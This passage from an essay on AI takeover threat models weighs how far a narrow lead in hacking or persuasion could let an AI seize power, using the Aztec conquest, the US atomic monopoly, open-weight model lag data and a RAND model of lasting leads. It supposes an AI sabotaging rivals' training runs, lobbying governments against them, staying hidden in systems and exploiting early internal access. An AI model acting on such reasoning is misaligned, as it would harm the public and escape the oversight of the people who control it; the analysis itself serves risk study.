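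The Spaniards' weapons were better than the Aztecs', but not unstoppable. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many replaced their metal armour with Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo credits much of the Spaniards' victory to tactics and diplomacy.

Critics attribute more of Cortés's victory over the Aztecs to disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help the Portuguese, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period, and that an empire that had lost 90 per cent of its strength would still have been far larger than Cortés's force. But a society that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command, and therefore its ability to coordinate its defence.

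The objection about local allies is stronger. According to a comment under the talk, local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Many native peoples wanted help against the Aztecs, so they used Cortés as much as he used them. According to another comment, the conquered empires were ten thousand times the size of the forces that attacked them. Allies on that scale would have multiplied Cortés's numbers by fifty, and a 90 per cent loss to disease would have cut the Aztecs' strength to a tenth. Together, the allies and the disease would reduce the ratio from ten thousand to one to twenty to one.

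This is consistent with Kokotajlo's view that conquest works by recruiting allies. An AI could likewise help one human faction against another. But to do that, it would need diplomacy as well as its best skill, whereas Cortés's men had the full range of human abilities. The conquest is better evidence that a moderate advantage across many skills can win quickly than that a single skill can.

Cortés's conquest of Mexico is also one of the successes. Kokotajlo estimates that six to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and both Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered Peru, nearly met the same end. Spain also did not fully control Mexico after two years. It left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through them, and direct rule took much longer to establish.

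The Aztecs had no time to copy Spanish ships, steel or cavalry. But Japan had time to build a modern army and industry in the few decades after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and it kept its independence.

Kokotajlo also observes that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, long before world growth took off around 1850. So power can shift well before the economy accelerates. But the Europeans kept their lead for centuries, while AI companies lead their rivals by months.

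### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States had a far greater advantage in weapons than Cortés had. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. Yet the United States did not gain world domination in those four years, and it could not even deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. In the spring of 1947 none was assembled, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry one. The stockpile then grew quickly, but in May 1949 a US military study concluded that even an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe, so the Soviet Union could retaliate even before it had a bomb.

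Americans were also unwilling to use the bombs for conquest. They wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to under 2 million in 1947. President Truman regarded the bomb as a last resort and put a civilian agency in charge of the stockpile. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, but the US government never made that threat.

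American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In the summer of 1949, their intelligence services considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Spies had already given Soviet scientists the American design, and the scientists knew from Hiroshima that such a bomb worked.

An AI might not share Truman's reluctance, so this history is only partly reassuring. The shortage of bombs is a more useful precedent than his reluctance for an AI whose skill brings power only through hardware, such as drones or missiles. But the shortage has little relevance to hacking, because an AI can copy a program thousands of times in an afternoon.

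### How fast rivals catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the best evidence on how long imitation takes in AI. For hacking, the main estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Epoch AI used its own index, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used one from Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose data outsiders cannot see.

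| Estimate | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | General | 4 to 6 months |
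| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | General | 8 to 10 months |

In AISI's July tests, open models trailed closed ones by less on short exercises than on long attacks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old model on exercises in particular skills. In the 32-step simulated attack on a company, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Rivals may therefore copy the parts of a skill before they can carry out a whole operation. They may also be able to run more copies, since an attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models.

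The lag had changed little by December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model whose weights came out in November with Anthropic's restricted model from June. The two did about equally well in three new simulated networks with stronger security.

A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

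A rival company caught up with Mythos Preview much faster, at least on one test. Anthropic announced the model in early April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the same month. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company attack, though Epoch AI estimates it was about four months behind in exploiting flaws. OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 before the announcement, so it was competing with Anthropic rather than copying it. Mantell and Stewart report that by October the leading companies were almost level on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just below the top.

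These comparisons can understate a lead because they count from a model's release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for three months and an open model matched it five months after release, the lead over open models would be eight months. Outsiders might not know the skill existed during the first three months. But rival companies also have unreleased models, so one company's lead over another may be longer or shorter than it looks.

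The leaders also keep improving while others catch up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke through in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A company can therefore stay five months ahead indefinitely, even though it has each new skill to itself for only five months. An AI would have to finish its attack within that time if it relied on one method, but might have longer if it could keep adopting newer ones.

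### Leads that fade and leads that grow

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies to find out when a lead in AI lasts. Sytsma calls an initial, time-limited lead a first-mover advantage. It becomes a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. On this view, whether a lead is growing matters more than how large it is.

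In the simplest version of the model, x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z is its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. Once any head start has ended, they change at the rates

x′ = −ax + βz

z′ = ρx − bz.

Here a and b are the rates at which the two advantages would fade by themselves as the follower catches up. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through wider use, and ρ measures how much its use grows as it improves. If a and b are positive, the gap shrinks when ab is greater than βρ and grows when it is smaller.

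For example, if a and b are both 0.14 a year, each advantage would halve in about five years by itself. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the combined lead takes about 17 years to halve. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the combined lead doubles about every 12 years.

A leader can also stay ahead by spending its extra income on chips, running more AI and learning from the results. Or its AI can speed up AI research directly, through the software feedback loop. In Sytsma's simulations, which cover thousands of combinations of assumptions, some leads fade and others grow. Followers do much better if they act while the gap is small. They can often delay or prevent a lead that grows through use and investment, but they have little effect on a lead from self-improving research once it is under way.

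The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that people can deploy it reliably and that nobody loses control of it. It therefore can't estimate the chance of an early AI takeover, but it helps to distinguish the ways a lead might last. Feedback through wide use and investment would be strongest once AI was doing much of the economy's work. Sytsma shows that AI need not be a perfect substitute for labour, but a lead in hacking or persuasion alone would still normally be a first-mover advantage.

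AI research is the main exception. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect even a small lead in automated research to become impossible to close. That expectation may be too strong, because a follower whose AI also speeds up its research could stay the same number of months behind. But as progress accelerates, the same delay could mean a larger gap in efficiency. If software efficiency doubles every three months, a five-month lead makes the leader's software about three times as efficient as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's software is 32 times as efficient.

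An AI could also lengthen its lead, without becoming more capable, by using its best skill to hold rivals back. An AI skilled at hacking could damage their training runs, and one skilled at persuasion could talk a government into restricting them. But sabotage would give people a reason to look for the saboteur.

### When defenders have the same skill

Defenders can adapt much faster if they have the same AI as the attackers. A model that can break into a program can also show the program's owner what to repair. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help analyse the July break-in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more.

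The arrival of GLM-5.3, an open model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, partly tested this argument. In April, Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert recalls in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he wrote that there was little public evidence of much change. Then, in "Black October", a rush of critical flaws in widely used software strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert still largely held his view, though he was nervous about it and said he was no security expert.

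So far, wide access to this level of skill has caused a lot of costly work but no collapse. That is weaker evidence about an AI with a skill nobody else has, because defenders had several months' notice of what GLM-5.3 could do, and because criminals mostly want money and may never try to gain lasting control.

The low rate of repairs is a serious weakness in the argument. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. Of 37,966 findings, the record marked 217 as fixed, or about one in 175. Since September it had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some findings were poor, and the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

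Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count by VulnCheck, a security company, leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Large companies are probably much further ahead than the count shows, but they also depend on open-source software that volunteers maintain.

Even a fix can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release.

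Access to the best tools is also unequal. About 200 organisations received Anthropic's restricted models early, which left out most of the world's hospitals and water companies. A critic in The Next Web's article says a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. An AI inside the company that made it might have a better head start than any of these groups, since it could use a new model before the company gave it to defenders.

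An attacker can also look for the weakest target. If 10,000 organisations each had a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all would resist would be less than one in 20,000. One success may be enough for theft or sabotage, but not for lasting control. The odds then turn against the AI, because it has to stay hidden in every system it relies on, while defenders may need to discover it only once.

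Defence takes longer still when people have to replace equipment. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. On land, by contrast, Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. A research AI might therefore face some defences that stay obsolete for years and others that are stronger than before.

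### Failures that give warning

Small failures could make people start defending themselves sooner. Kokotajlo calls these "warning shots", failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one. Suppose each takeover attempt has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding and a 20 per cent chance of failing publicly, and otherwise fails unnoticed. There would then be an 80 per cent chance that people see a failure before any attempt succeeds.

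The July break-in at Hugging Face was such a warning, and OpenAI responded by delaying its largest training runs. But if an incident does little harm, people may conclude that the danger is small, or fix one fault but not its cause. Other AI systems can also learn from the failure.

Even a warning that everyone understands may come too late. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred of his men. Smallpox struck the city that autumn. Cortés returned the following spring with tens of thousands of allies and thirteen small warships for the surrounding lake, and the city fell in August.
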